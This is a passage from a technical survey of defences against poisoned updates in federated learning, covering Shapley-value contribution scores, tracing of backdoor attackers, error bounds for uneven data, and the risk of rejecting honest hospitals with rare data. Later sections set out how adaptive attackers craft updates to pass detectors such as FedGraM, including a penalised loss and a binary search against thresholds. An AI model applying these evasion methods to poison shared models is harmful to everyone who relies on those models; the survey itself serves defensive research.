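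These tests included poor data but no attackers who crafted their updates. SPACE also replaces negative Shapley values with zero, which makes sense for payments but discards useful evidence for detection. M's −11.7 would become 0, the same as for a client who adds nothing. The score also depends on the class centres a client reports, so it is weak evidence about an update the client sends later.

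Per-round values have another weakness, which Zeng, Tian and colleagues, in *Ripple Shapley*, try to correct. They treat each round separately, although an early update also changes the starting point of every later round. Ripple Shapley divides the effect of each training example into an immediate part, called the drop, and a later part, called the ripple. The drop is the improvement in validation loss from training on the example, weighted by the client's share of the data. For the ripple, let $\delta$ be the change that the example made to the global model in round $t$. Its effect on the loss $L$ after $r$ rounds is approximately

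$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{t+r}}\;\prod_{l=1}^{r-1}\big(I-\eta H_{t+l}\big)\;\delta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Each factor shows how one round of training changes what remains of $\delta$. In a model with one parameter and $\eta H=0.1$, every round removes a tenth, so about 12% of the change is left after 20 rounds. Zeng and colleagues observed that most ripple values hardly changed beyond a depth of 20 rounds. They avoid handling the full matrices by keeping only their 20 most important directions.

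The timings are for 100 training rounds, averaged over MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. S-FedAvg in the table is an earlier method that filters clients using sampled orders.

| Method | Seconds | Multiple of plain training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain training | 481 | 1 |
| Ripple Shapley | 985 | 2.05 |
| S-FedAvg | 4,532 | 9.4 |
| Federated Shapley value | 48,283 | 100 |
| ShapleyFL | 61,438 | 128 |

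Ripple Shapley is fast enough to run during training, but it is a weak basis for detecting Byzantine clients because they compute and upload the drop themselves. A malicious client therefore supplies part of its own score. Zeng and colleagues tested the method with noisy, irrelevant and unbalanced data. They used the scores to set half of each client's weight and judged them by whether the global model improved. The other half came from the size of the client's data set, so even a client with a score of zero would have kept some influence.

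### From scores to exclusion

ShapleyFL also uses its scores as weights. In each round, it rescales the Shapley values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then mixes the result with each client's earlier scores. In the three-client example, A and B would get 1 and M would get 0 before mixing. The lowest-scoring client gets 0 for the round even if everyone is honest, but mixing in earlier scores reduces the effect.

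Sun and colleagues tested this in simulations with uneven data and five kinds of problems, including wrong labels and poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was up to 8.1% better than with plain averaging and up to 11.0% better than with a rule based on the geometric median. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy fell sharply under every method when malicious clients swapped labels among the existing classes. They suggest that the malicious updates still did great harm after their weights had fallen, which supports removing attackers altogether.

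Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, do this by dividing the clients into two groups according to their Shapley values. (ShapleyFL and Ripple Shapley use the name FedSV for the federated Shapley value by Wang, Rausch and colleagues, which is a different method.) The server estimates every client's value in each round from sampled orders and combines it with earlier estimates. It then sorts the clients and looks for the split that leaves the scores in each group closest to that group's mean. Let $C_{\text{low}}$ and $C_{\text{high}}$ be the sums of squared distances from the two means, and $C_{\text{all}}$ the same sum with everyone in one group. The server excludes the lower group if

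$$C_{\text{low}}+C_{\text{high}}\le C_{\text{all}}-\lambda .$$

With the scores 33.3, 33.3 and −11.7 from the example, $C_{\text{all}}$ is 1,350. Putting M in a group of its own reduces the sum to 0, so the server excludes M.

The penalty $\lambda$ determines how clear the split must be. Otmani and colleagues set it to 0 in their experiments. Splitting a list never increases the sum, so at $\lambda = 0$ the condition always holds and the server excludes at least one client in every round. If three honest clients scored 30, 34 and 36, the server would exclude the one that scored 30. The simulations had between four and ten malicious clients out of 20, so they did not test the effect of these exclusions when nobody attacks.

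All 20 clients took part in every round, and each had images of only three of the ten MNIST digits. The malicious clients reversed the sign of their models' weights. Over 100 rounds and 20 repetitions, FedSV's accuracy stayed close to what plain averaging achieved without an attack, even when half the clients were malicious. With 40% malicious clients, Multi-Krum did about as well if the server was told how many there were, but at 50% it failed. FedSV kept at least 80% of the attack-free accuracy in every run.

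These results support the claim that a test on reference data can work without an honest majority, but only against an attack that is easy to detect, since reversing all the weights usually ruins a model's accuracy. Otmani and colleagues say their results for random noise and backdoors were similar, but do not show those results. They also leave out their CIFAR-10 experiment and give no false positive or false negative rates.

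### Scores that change with the aggregation rule

Malicious clients can inflate their scores, as the ACE attack does, but scores can also be unreliable when every client is honest. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FEDRANDOM*, build on their earlier finding that a client's Shapley value depends heavily on the rule the server uses to combine updates, so the same client with the same data may look much less valuable under one rule than under another. In that study, no rule consistently came closest to the baseline.

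Geimer and colleagues' remedy, FedRandom, is to train several times and average the scores. In each round, FedRandom randomly picks one of five aggregation rules, either plain averaging or a variant that adds momentum or adapts the step size. The researchers ran it 30 times in each of 324 simulated settings and compared it with running eight fixed rules once each. FedRandom's scores varied less from run to run in 303 settings, and its average score was closer to the assumed true contribution in 275.

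Some of the drop in variation follows from the design, because switching between rules in every round averages out their differences. The improvement in accuracy was often modest. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and two passes over the local data per round, the distance from the assumed truth, which was each client's share of the data, fell from 0.245 to 0.214. That assumption would be wrong for an attacker with a large data set. The simulations included no attackers. The 30 extra training runs would be practical only for a small group of organisations.

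Detection can tolerate more noise than payment. If A's score moved from 33 to 28, A might lose money, but it would still be far above M at −12. Instability matters more when an attacker does only slight damage in each round, because the gap between its score and an honest client's may then be no larger than the change in score caused by switching aggregation rules. Averaging scores over many rounds reduces random errors but cannot correct a bias that the rule introduces.

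### Backdoors and tracing

Backdoors are a more basic problem for contribution scores because they barely change accuracy on clean data. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points per attacker, far too little to stand out from ordinary differences between clients. More exact Shapley values would not help, because the reference data contain no backdoor triggers.

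The server could measure the right effect if it had an input with the trigger. It rarely has one during training, but after deployment somebody may notice a suspicious mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a mistake to find the clients who caused it. Its method, FLForensics, requires the server to store the global model and all updates at regular checkpoints during training.

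Suppose the finished model assigns the wrong label $y$ to an input $x$. Let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the loss the model would have if $y$ were correct. A low loss means that the model is confident in its mistake, so the server looks for updates that reduced this loss. Client $i$'s influence score is

$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}\Delta_i^{t},$$

where $\Delta_i^t$ is the client's update in round $t$, $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate, and the sum covers the checkpoints in which the client took part. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update in the opposite direction gets a positive score. In practice, Jia and colleagues scale every update to length 1 first. The calculation needs no groups of clients because it treats the loss as a straight line near the current model. On a straight line, an update has the same effect whichever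 other updates the server adds before it.

An honest client can also get a high score. If $y$ is "cat", a client with mostly cat pictures also pushes the model towards answering "cat". FLForensics computes a second score, $s'_i$, for an input without the trigger, such as random noise, with the same label $y$. The honest client should score high on both inputs because its update favours "cat" in general, while a malicious client should score high only on the input with the trigger.

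The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and sets aside every group whose average $s_i$ is zero or less. For each remaining group, it computes the ratio of total $s'_i$ to total $s_i$, and it flags the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all remaining groups combined. Suppose five attackers each have scores of $s=8$ and $s'=2$, and five honest clients with many cat pictures each have $s=4$ and $s'=6$. The two groups' ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and the combined ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so the server flags only the attackers.

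Jia and colleagues also prove that malicious clients have a smaller gap $s'_i-s_i$ than honest ones, but the proof assumes much of the result, because their definition of an attack requires every malicious update to favour the wrong answer on $x$ at least as much as any honest update does. The experiments are better evidence. They covered four image data sets and one of tweets, mostly with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In all 15 combinations of data set and attack, FLForensics classified at least 95% of the clients correctly and flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. Without the second score, it flagged ten of the 80 honest clients in the standard CIFAR-10 test. FLDetector, a method that looks for inconsistent updates during training, classified every client wrongly on three of the image data sets when the attackers used *A Little Is Enough*.

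An attacker can reduce its influence score by attacking less often. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in percentages, when each malicious client attacked with a certain probability in each round.

| Probability of attacking | Backdoor success | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 61.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 35 |

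Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can escape detection only by giving up most of the attack's effect. This is true on average, but a backdoor that works on one input in five may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The attackers in this test also ignored the server's checkpoint schedule, which was every tenth round, when choosing which rounds to attack. An attacker who knew the schedule could behave honestly in those rounds, so a real server should store checkpoints at unpredictable times.

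The method can also flag honest clients. If any group has a positive average score, at least one such group must have a ratio no higher than the overall ratio, so the server will flag someone even if the mistake had nothing to do with an attack. In one test with a trigger of 2 by 2 pixels, the backdoor worked on only 0.1% of inputs, and FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. Jia and colleagues report that an adapted version can first check whether a mistake comes from an attack.

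Storage is a smaller obstacle. Saving 150 checkpoints of the CIFAR-10 model took 15.2 gigabytes, and in a test with only ten checkpoints the method still classified 97% of clients correctly. Once it has identified the attackers, the server can retrain without them. In the CIFAR-10 case where FLForensics had missed 10% of the malicious clients, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy on ordinary inputs from 81.9% to 82.8%. But tracing cannot begin until the poisoned model is in use and somebody has noticed one of its mistakes.

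## Whether honest participants with unusual data can be told from attackers

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to recognise skin diseases, and only one of them treats patients with a particular rare disease. Because its data differ, that hospital's update points in an unusual direction, and its local model arranges features differently from the others. After training on its own patients, the local model may also be less accurate on the other hospitals' patients. An attacker's update can have all of these properties. If the server rejects the hospital, the global model never learns to recognise the disease, though its average accuracy may hardly fall.

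### What the updates alone can reveal

Updates alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. Suppose the model has a single parameter $w$ and hospital $i$'s loss is $\tfrac12(w-c_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the value that best fits its data. Nine hospitals have $c_i=0$ and the tenth has $c_i=10$. If the tenth is honest, the best shared value is the mean, 1. If it is an attacker pretending to have such data, the best value for the nine honest hospitals is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least 0.5 away from the best value in one of them.

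Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general lower bound of this kind. For any training method, there are honest clients and an attack for which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat w)\rVert^2\;\ge\;C\,\delta\,\zeta^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\delta$ is the malicious share of clients, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The gradient $\nabla f$ is zero at the best model, so the left side measures how far the result falls short of it, averaged over any randomness in the method. The term $\zeta^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, so it measures how uneven the data are. In the hospital example, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta^2=9$, so the unavoidable squared error of 0.25 is about 0.28 times their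 product.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds or clients, so neither longer training nor recruiting more hospitals in the same proportions lowers it. Unless the server has other information, the bound falls only if attackers make up a smaller share of clients or honest clients' data are more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier work overcame uneven data when the server held the entire training set, as when a company spreads its own training over rented computers, but hospitals cannot pool their data in this way.

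Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that $\zeta$ often has no finite value. They give an example with two clients and one parameter $\theta$, in which one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always zero. The average squared distance from the mean is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit. They therefore let the honest clients' disagreement grow with the average gradient, up to $G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. With $f_m$ malicious clients out of $n$, the error of any method is then at least of the order

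$$\frac{f_m}{n-(2+B^2)f_m}\,G^2 .$$

No method can give a guarantee once the malicious share of clients reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is one half when $B=0$ and lower otherwise. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the coefficient of $G^2$ is 0.33 when $B^2=0$ and 1 when $B^2=2$. When $B^2=3$, the 20 malicious clients reach the limit, and no guarantee is possible.

In this version of the bound, $G^2$ must be at least as large as the variance of the honest gradients at the best shared model. If one large network can fit all ten hospitals' data, every hospital's gradient is zero at that point, so $G$ can be zero too and honest clients need not conflict. The hospitals in the example had to compromise on one number, but a network with millions of parameters may learn the rare disease without forgetting the common ones. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum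 when one network can fit all the honest clients' data.

The bounds describe the worst case, so they do not show that a server will always confuse the hospital with an attacker. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest clients, each holding one distinct data point, and three malicious ones. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied a trimmed mean. This succeeded against four standard attacks, although the older theory could not explain why.

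### Losing honest clients without rejecting them

A server can ignore unusual clients without classifying anyone as malicious. In the earlier example with 16 honest clients, a robust rule had to ignore the seven whose values differed from the majority's.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and no attackers. The clients' data were uneven, and some digits were much more common than others. Another simulation also used uneven data, but all digits were equally common and five of the 25 clients were malicious. These five ran a "mimic" attack, in which they all copied the update of the same honest client. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

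| Rule | No attackers | Mimic attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with Krum and the medians in the test without attackers learned only the two or three most common digits. Such models could reach 80% to 90% accuracy only if the test images were unbalanced too.

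The mimic attack is an extreme case for detection because the attackers copy an honest client's update. No test of a single update's features or contribution can separate the copy from the original. A server could detect that six clients sent identical updates, but rejecting all six would also exclude the honest client, and the attackers could hide the duplication by adding a little noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server puts the updates into random groups of $s$, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, so the hospital's update stands out less. This gives unusual clients more influence without determining whether they are honest. However, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and groups of two, up to ten of the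 50 averages are corrupted, which raises the malicious share from 10% to as much as 20%.

### How often screening rejects honest updates

Shrestha and Joshi measured how often a server rejects honest updates while trying to identify attackers. Their simulation, introduced earlier, has 40 honest clients, 10 attackers that shift every label by one, and a server with 1,000 labelled digits. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

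An update must pass two tests. For the contribution test, the server adds the update to the current global model, measures the change in accuracy on its 1,000 digits, and compares this change with the median change for that round. The update fails if it is more than 3.5 robust standard deviations below the median. This is more lenient than requiring every update to raise accuracy, which an honest client with unusual data may fail to do. The other test compares the update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and $r$ is the update's length divided by the median length, the update needs a score of at least 0.55 on

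$$D=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\;e^{-\max(0,\,r-1.5)} .$$

The table shows the share of updates that passed both tests. Its last two rows correspond to the error rates given earlier for this rule. The first row adds results from a run without attackers.

| Dirichlet parameter | Malicious clients | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | none | – | 89.90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.18% | 90.30% |
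| 0.1 | 20% | 11.45% | 76.90% |

At a parameter of 0.5, the server rejects about one honest update in ten whether or not anyone is attacking. These rejections barely reduce the model's accuracy, which was 0.13 points below that of plain averaging when there was no attack. With more uneven data, the server rejects honest updates and accepts malicious ones more than twice as often. Stricter thresholds would let through fewer malicious updates but reject even more honest ones, so changing the thresholds alone cannot undo both increases.

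The direction test probably causes some of the honest rejections. An update of normal length fails if its angle to the median is more than about 84 degrees (a cosine below 0.1). In a model with 105,866 parameters, an update that has little in common with the others can easily be almost at a right angle to the median. The server would then reject the hospital even if its update improved the model. Shrestha and Joshi do not report how many updates failed each test.

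They also point out that the averages do not show which honest clients lost updates. If the rejections at a parameter of 0.1 were spread evenly, each honest client would lose about a quarter of its updates and the model would still learn from everyone's data. If they always fell on the same clients, they would exclude about nine of the 40 honest clients altogether.

Evidence from many rounds separates honest from malicious clients better than a single update does. The server in this study keeps a running trust score for each client, based on both measures and the client's past behaviour. With a parameter of 0.5, the scores of honest and malicious clients did not overlap at the end of training. At 0.1, the share of malicious clients below the best cut-off was about 96 percentage points higher than the share of honest clients. Catching every attacker while wrongly flagging 4% of honest clients,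 for example, would give a gap of that size. But a real server would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which clients were malicious, and the attackers in this study behaved the same way in every round.

Another way to set the threshold is to measure normal variation before any attack. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the opening rounds are free of attackers. In these rounds, the server groups updates by cosine similarity and records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in the largest dense group. Later it excludes updates that do not fit this profile. The profile adapts to the clients, but it describes the majority, so a hospital whose update falls outside the largest group in the opening rounds will also look abnormal later.

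### The argument for combining features with contribution

Features show whether a client is unusual, and contribution shows whether its update helps. A server that knows both can distinguish four cases.

| | The update improves the model | The update makes the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual features** | Honest client with rare data | Attacker who damages the model |
| **Ordinary features** | Typical honest client, or a backdoor attacker | Client with wrong labels, by accident or on purpose |

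The hospital belongs in the top left cell, and the attacker it resembles in the top right. A test based only on features would reject both.

Clients in the bottom right cell have models that separate the classes normally but give wrong answers. Label flipping can have this effect, and an honest client with badly labelled data looks the same. The server can give such an update less weight without knowing the client's intention, because the update harms the model in either case.

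If an attacker plants a backdoor with an update of normal size, both the update's features and its contribution may look normal on clean reference images. Combining the two signals could even help this attacker, because a server that accepts unusual features whenever the contribution is positive restricts the attacker less than a feature test alone would.

The statistical case for using two tests depends on them making different errors. Suppose each test flags 90% of attackers and 20% of honest clients. If the errors are independent, a server that rejects only clients flagged by both tests removes 81% of attackers and 4% of honest clients. If it rejects clients flagged by either test, it removes 99% of attackers but 36% of honest clients. Shrestha and Joshi use the stricter kind of rule, which rejects a client that fails either test.

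Unusual data can cause both errors at once. The 2026 defence *TriGuard-FL* uses HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, in its experiments. The test set has 1,512 images in seven classes, and only 44 show dermatofibroma, a benign growth. Suppose one hospital has all the dermatofibroma training images, and its update raises accuracy on that class from 0% to 100%. This raises overall accuracy by 2.9 points, but the gain disappears if the update also turns 3% of the answers on the other images from right to wrong. If the server averaged the accuracies of the seven classes instead, it would measure a gain of 14.3 points and a loss of about 2.6. If its reference data had no dermatofibroma images, it would measure only the loss and place the hospital in the same cell as the attacker.

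### HadAGG

*Malicious or Benign?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this argument closely. Its method, HadAGG, uses cosine similarity and the federated Shapley value to sort updates into benign, malicious, and anomalous but benign. The last group is meant for clients like the hospital. HadAGG computes the Shapley value from a score that combines the model's loss with its accuracy. Including the loss should help a client with a rare class, because the loss can fall as the model becomes less confident in a wrong answer, before the answer changes.

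HadAGG corrects updates it flags as malicious by gradient projection instead of discarding them. Projection generally removes the part of an update that lies along a chosen direction. If the trusted direction is (1, 0) and a client sends (−3, 2), removing the part that points against the trusted direction leaves (0, 2). An honest client that is wrongly flagged therefore loses only part of its update, but an attacker also benefits if its backdoor lies in the part that remains.

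Zhang and colleagues report that HadAGG outperforms existing robust aggregation methods under several attacks. Showing that HadAGG needs both of its signals would require testing it with each one removed, which a comparison with other complete methods does not do. HadAGG also measures the direction of updates rather than the separation of class centres, so its results are only indirect evidence for combining contribution with features.

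### Secure-CHG

In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) use different signals at different stages of training. They had observed that Multi-Krum stopped working after about 20 rounds of a simulation in which 20% of clients relabelled cats as dogs. Over the next 30 rounds, the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average.

They attribute this to all updates shrinking towards zero as training converges, so that malicious ones no longer stand out. Shrinking cannot be the whole reason, because Multi-Krum would select the same updates if every update were half as long. Honest clients' gradients also need not vanish at the best shared model when data is uneven across clients, as the bound by Allouah and colleagues shows. More likely, the direction that honest updates share weakens while the differences between them remain, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish.

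Early in training, Secure-CHG filters updates with cosine similarity and FL-Defender, an existing detector. Once the model is close to convergence, it switches to a contribution score that combines each update with the client's "hardness", meaning the client's loss on its own training data. Che and colleagues derive a formula for the Shapley value of this score, so the server doesn't need reference data or have to test every group of clients. A running trust score then turns the contributions into weights.

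The method assumes that malicious clients keep a high loss because their task conflicts with everyone else's. The hospital may also have a high loss, since the global model has not yet learned its rare disease. Hardness, like direction, can therefore fail to distinguish the hospital from an attacker, and it relies on a number that the client itself reports. Che and colleagues criticise contribution scores based on cosine similarity for penalising clients with rare features, yet their own early filter could exclude such a client before the contribution stage begins.

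In the paper's experiments, Secure-CHG reduced the success rate of advanced backdoors by a factor of 2.3 compared with Krum and 2.0 compared with the trimmed mean. The complete system therefore did better than these two older defences, but the comparison does not show whether it needs both stages, because neither Krum nor the trimmed mean uses a contribution score.

### TriGuard-FL and its predecessor

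TriGuard-FL grew out of FAVD, which Kumar, Jha and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation*. FAVD filters training examples on the client before they can affect the model. Clients send the server noisy summaries of their features, and the server combines these into a global mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, which describes how the features vary together. A client keeps an example $x$ with features $\phi(x)$ only if

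$$(\phi(x)-\mu_g)^{\top}\Sigma_g^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_g)<\gamma .$$

The filter measures squared distance from the global mean, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If a rare disease looks very different from the common ones, the filter can discard the images that make the hospital valuable. FAVD is also limited to attackers who change their data. Kumar and colleagues assume that filtering and training take place in a trusted execution environment, a part of the client's hardware that the attacker cannot tamper with.

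TriGuard-FL keeps this filter and adds a score for the whole client. The client computes the mean and covariance of its embeddings, and its score is the maximum mean discrepancy between a normal distribution with that mean and covariance and the global distribution. This score measures distance in feature space, not the client's effect on the global model, although TriGuard-FL calls this part "verifiable client contribution". A client with unusual features therefore gets a poor score even if its update helps, so the score cannot identify the honest client in the top left cell of the table.

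An uneven mix of classes alone can worsen a client's score, because each client sends one mean for all its data. In the earlier graph-paper example, the class centres for cats and trucks were at (2, 4) and (10, 10). A client with equal numbers of both has an overall mean of (6, 7). A client with 90% trucks has a mean of (9.2, 9.4), which is 4 units away, even though both clients have the same centre for each class.

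In each round, the server treats the 20% of clients with the largest distances as low-trust. If all 100 clients take part and nobody attacks, 20 honest clients get this label. In the CIFAR-10 tests, where 50 of the 100 clients are malicious, at least 30 malicious clients stay in the trusted group. TriGuard-FL reports that on average 93% of honest clients stayed in the trusted group on CIFAR-10. If this figure comes from the same set-up, the trusted group of 80 contained about 46 honest clients and 34 malicious ones.

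The server then changes each low-trust update $\Delta_i$ using the average trusted update $g$:

$$\Delta_i'=\Delta_i-a_i\,\frac{\langle g,\Delta_i\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\varepsilon}\,g ,$$

where $a_i$ controls the strength of the correction and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $g=(1,0)$ and full strength, a harmful update of (−3, 2) becomes (0, 2). But an honest update of (3, 2) also becomes (0, 2), so the hospital loses the part of its update that agreed with everyone else's. The published formula also gives clients more weight as their distance increases, which contradicts the accompanying text and is probably a mistake.

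Among the three combined methods, only TriGuard-FL has results available here with individual parts removed. The attack adds small, deliberately misleading changes to half of each malicious client's images, and the data are uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack.

| Example filter | Client score | Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No | No | No | 70.3 |
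| Yes | No | No | 75.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 72.3 |
| No | No | Yes | 72.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 78.7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 73.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 84.7 |

Removing the example filter from the full method lowers performance by 11.4 points, removing the client score lowers it by 6.0, and removing the correction lowers it by 5.3, so all three parts help against this attack. Both the filter and the score measure distance in the same feature space, so the experiment does not test whether features and contribution complement each other.

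TriGuard-FL does not make clear how many clean examples its filter discards. It reports a "benign retention fidelity" of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and defines this as the share of clean examples wrongly discarded. A loss of 78% would be hard to reconcile with the method's accuracy of about 95% when there is no attack. If the number is instead the share retained, as the name suggests, the filter discards 22% of clean examples.

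The HAM10000 results do not show what happens to rare classes either. With 20 clients, five of them malicious, and the same attack and Dirichlet parameter, TriGuard-FL reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the best competing defence. These figures are averages over all test images, so a model that misclassified every dermatofibroma could still score 97.1%.

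## Whether an attacker who knows the feature test can pass it

Feature-based defences compute a score from each local model and distrust models whose score looks wrong. An attacker who knows how the server computes the score can compute it too. If the server rejects any model $w$ whose score $s(w)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the attacker can train its model to minimise

$$L_{\text{harm}}(w)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(w)-\tau\big),$$

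where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the attack works and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for failing the test. Ordinary gradient descent can do this whenever the score changes smoothly with the model's parameters, as FedGraM's does. The attacker can estimate $\tau$ by training a few honest models on the clients it controls.

Some scores do not change smoothly, for example because they depend on how the server groups clients. The attacker can then search for an update that passes. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which designs attacks on several recent detectors, describes a binary search between an honest update and the one the attacker wants to send. Suppose the honest update scores 1.8, the desired one scores 2.8, the score rises evenly between them and the threshold is 2.1. The attacker first tries the update halfway between them, which scores 2.3 and fails, then the one a quarter of the way along,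 which scores 2.05 and passes. A few more steps bring the attacker close to the limit, 30% of the way along.

An attacker who knows the test can always find an update that passes, because an honest update passes, so a test should be judged by how much harm an update can do and still pass. Yang, Gu and He, in *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, express existing adaptive attacks as a single optimisation problem and conclude that detectors have to target the cost function that the attacker optimises. A test is strong if the attacker must give up most of the damage to pass it, rather than just changing the update's score while doing the same damage.

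### FedGraM's adaptive test

FedGraM removes the 30% of local models whose embeddings of different classes point in the most similar directions. Wu and colleagues designed an attack specifically to pass it. The malicious clients follow the normal training procedure but replace the usual loss with

$$L(w)=\log\,\mathbb E_{x_1,x_2}\Big[e^{-\lVert f(\phi;x_1)-f(\phi;x_2)\rVert^2}\Big],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are images from the client's own data. Inside the average, two images with identical embeddings count 1, two at a distance of 1 count 0.37 and two at a distance of 2 count 0.02. Training therefore mainly pushes apart embeddings that are still close together. The formula contains no labels, so it separates two cats as readily as a cat and a truck. The resulting model spreads its embeddings widely, as FedGraM requires, but an image's position no longer indicates its class.

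The table gives the global model's accuracy (%) under this attack when the server combines the remaining models by plain averaging or by the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter.

| Data set | Dirichlet parameter | FedGraM, then plain averaging | FedGraM, then trimmed mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 22.04 | 72.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 40.50 | 65.77 |
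| SVHN | 10 | 34.95 | 93.20 |
| SVHN | 0.2 | 43.63 | 92.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.39 | 42.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 11.71 | 37.82 |

When FedGraM is used with plain averaging, the adaptive attack defeats it. FedGraM kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 72% or more under the seven standard untargeted attacks when the data were spread nearly evenly across clients. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy was only 22%, about the same as the 23.6% for plain averaging with no defence under the Min-Sum attack.

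The attack did less damage when the data were uneven, although uneven data usually help attackers. This may be because a malicious client with images of only a few classes learns to spread apart only those classes. The server's reference images of the remaining classes would then stay close together, so FedGraM would catch more of the malicious models. Wu and colleagues do not report how many it caught.

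This attacker's loss, as printed, falls when embeddings become longer. Extra length does not improve the score, because FedGraM scales every embedding to length 1 before comparing them. An attacker who trained directly on FedGraM's score could probably pass with smaller changes to its parameters.

### Whether the trimmed mean closes the gap

Wu and colleagues conclude that FedGraM combined with the trimmed mean withstands an attacker who knows the test. They argue that passing FedGraM makes malicious models differ more from honest ones, so a rule that limits outliers can limit their influence. The results with the trimmed mean fit this explanation, since accuracy stayed close to its level under the standard attacks.

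However, the attacker in this test tried to pass only FedGraM. Training that ignores labels moves a model's parameters far from those of honest models, and the trimmed mean is best at removing extreme values. It does much worse against attackers who stay within the range of honest models. On the same nearly even CIFAR-10 data, *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean to 57.6%. The results also do not show whether FedGraM helped, because Wu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack against the trimmed mean alone.

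FedGraM could make an attack more damaging if the attackers pass its test. In the main simulation, the server receives 50 models per round, of which five are malicious on average. If all five pass, the 15 models that FedGraM removes are honest, and the malicious share rises from 10% to 5 out of 35, or 14%. The trimmed mean is sensitive to this share. In tests by Wu and colleagues with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under *A Little Is Enough* fell from 65.6% to 48.8% as the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 15%.

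The basic form of *A Little Is Enough* does not pass FedGraM. But an attacker may be able to satisfy both defences, because FedGraM examines only the representation layers. A malicious client could train those layers honestly and alter only the decision layers, which would give it the same FedGraM score as an honest client. If the server used plain averaging, the attacker could also choose the global model's decision layers freely by sending an oversized update for them, so it would give up nothing by passing FedGraM. With the trimmed mean, the attacker would have to keep the decision layers within the honest range. It is unclear how much damage it could still do, because the features would remain intact and honest clients would partly repair the decision layers in every round.

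Testing the conclusion properly would require an attacker who solves

$$\max_{w}\;L_{\text{task}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(w)\le\tau\;\;\text{and}\;\;|w_j-\mu_j|\le z\,\sigma_j\;\text{ for every parameter } j .$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which this attacker wants to raise, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The experiment should run this attack against FedGraM alone, the trimmed mean alone and the two together, and report how many malicious models pass. It should also test the version that alters only the decision layers. If the combination still reached about 72% on nearly even CIFAR-10 data, that would be good evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion. If it fell to the trimmed mean's 57.6% or below, FedGraM would add nothing against an attacker who knows both defences.

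### GeminiGuard's adaptive test

GeminiGuard, which filters clients by their parameters and then weights them by the activations of their hidden layers, has faced an attacker closer to this design. Lyu and colleagues gave their attacker four goals at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L(\mathcal D_{\text{mal}})+\lambda L(\mathcal D_{\text{train}})+\rho\,d_{\text{update}}+\eta\,d_{\text{layers}} .$$

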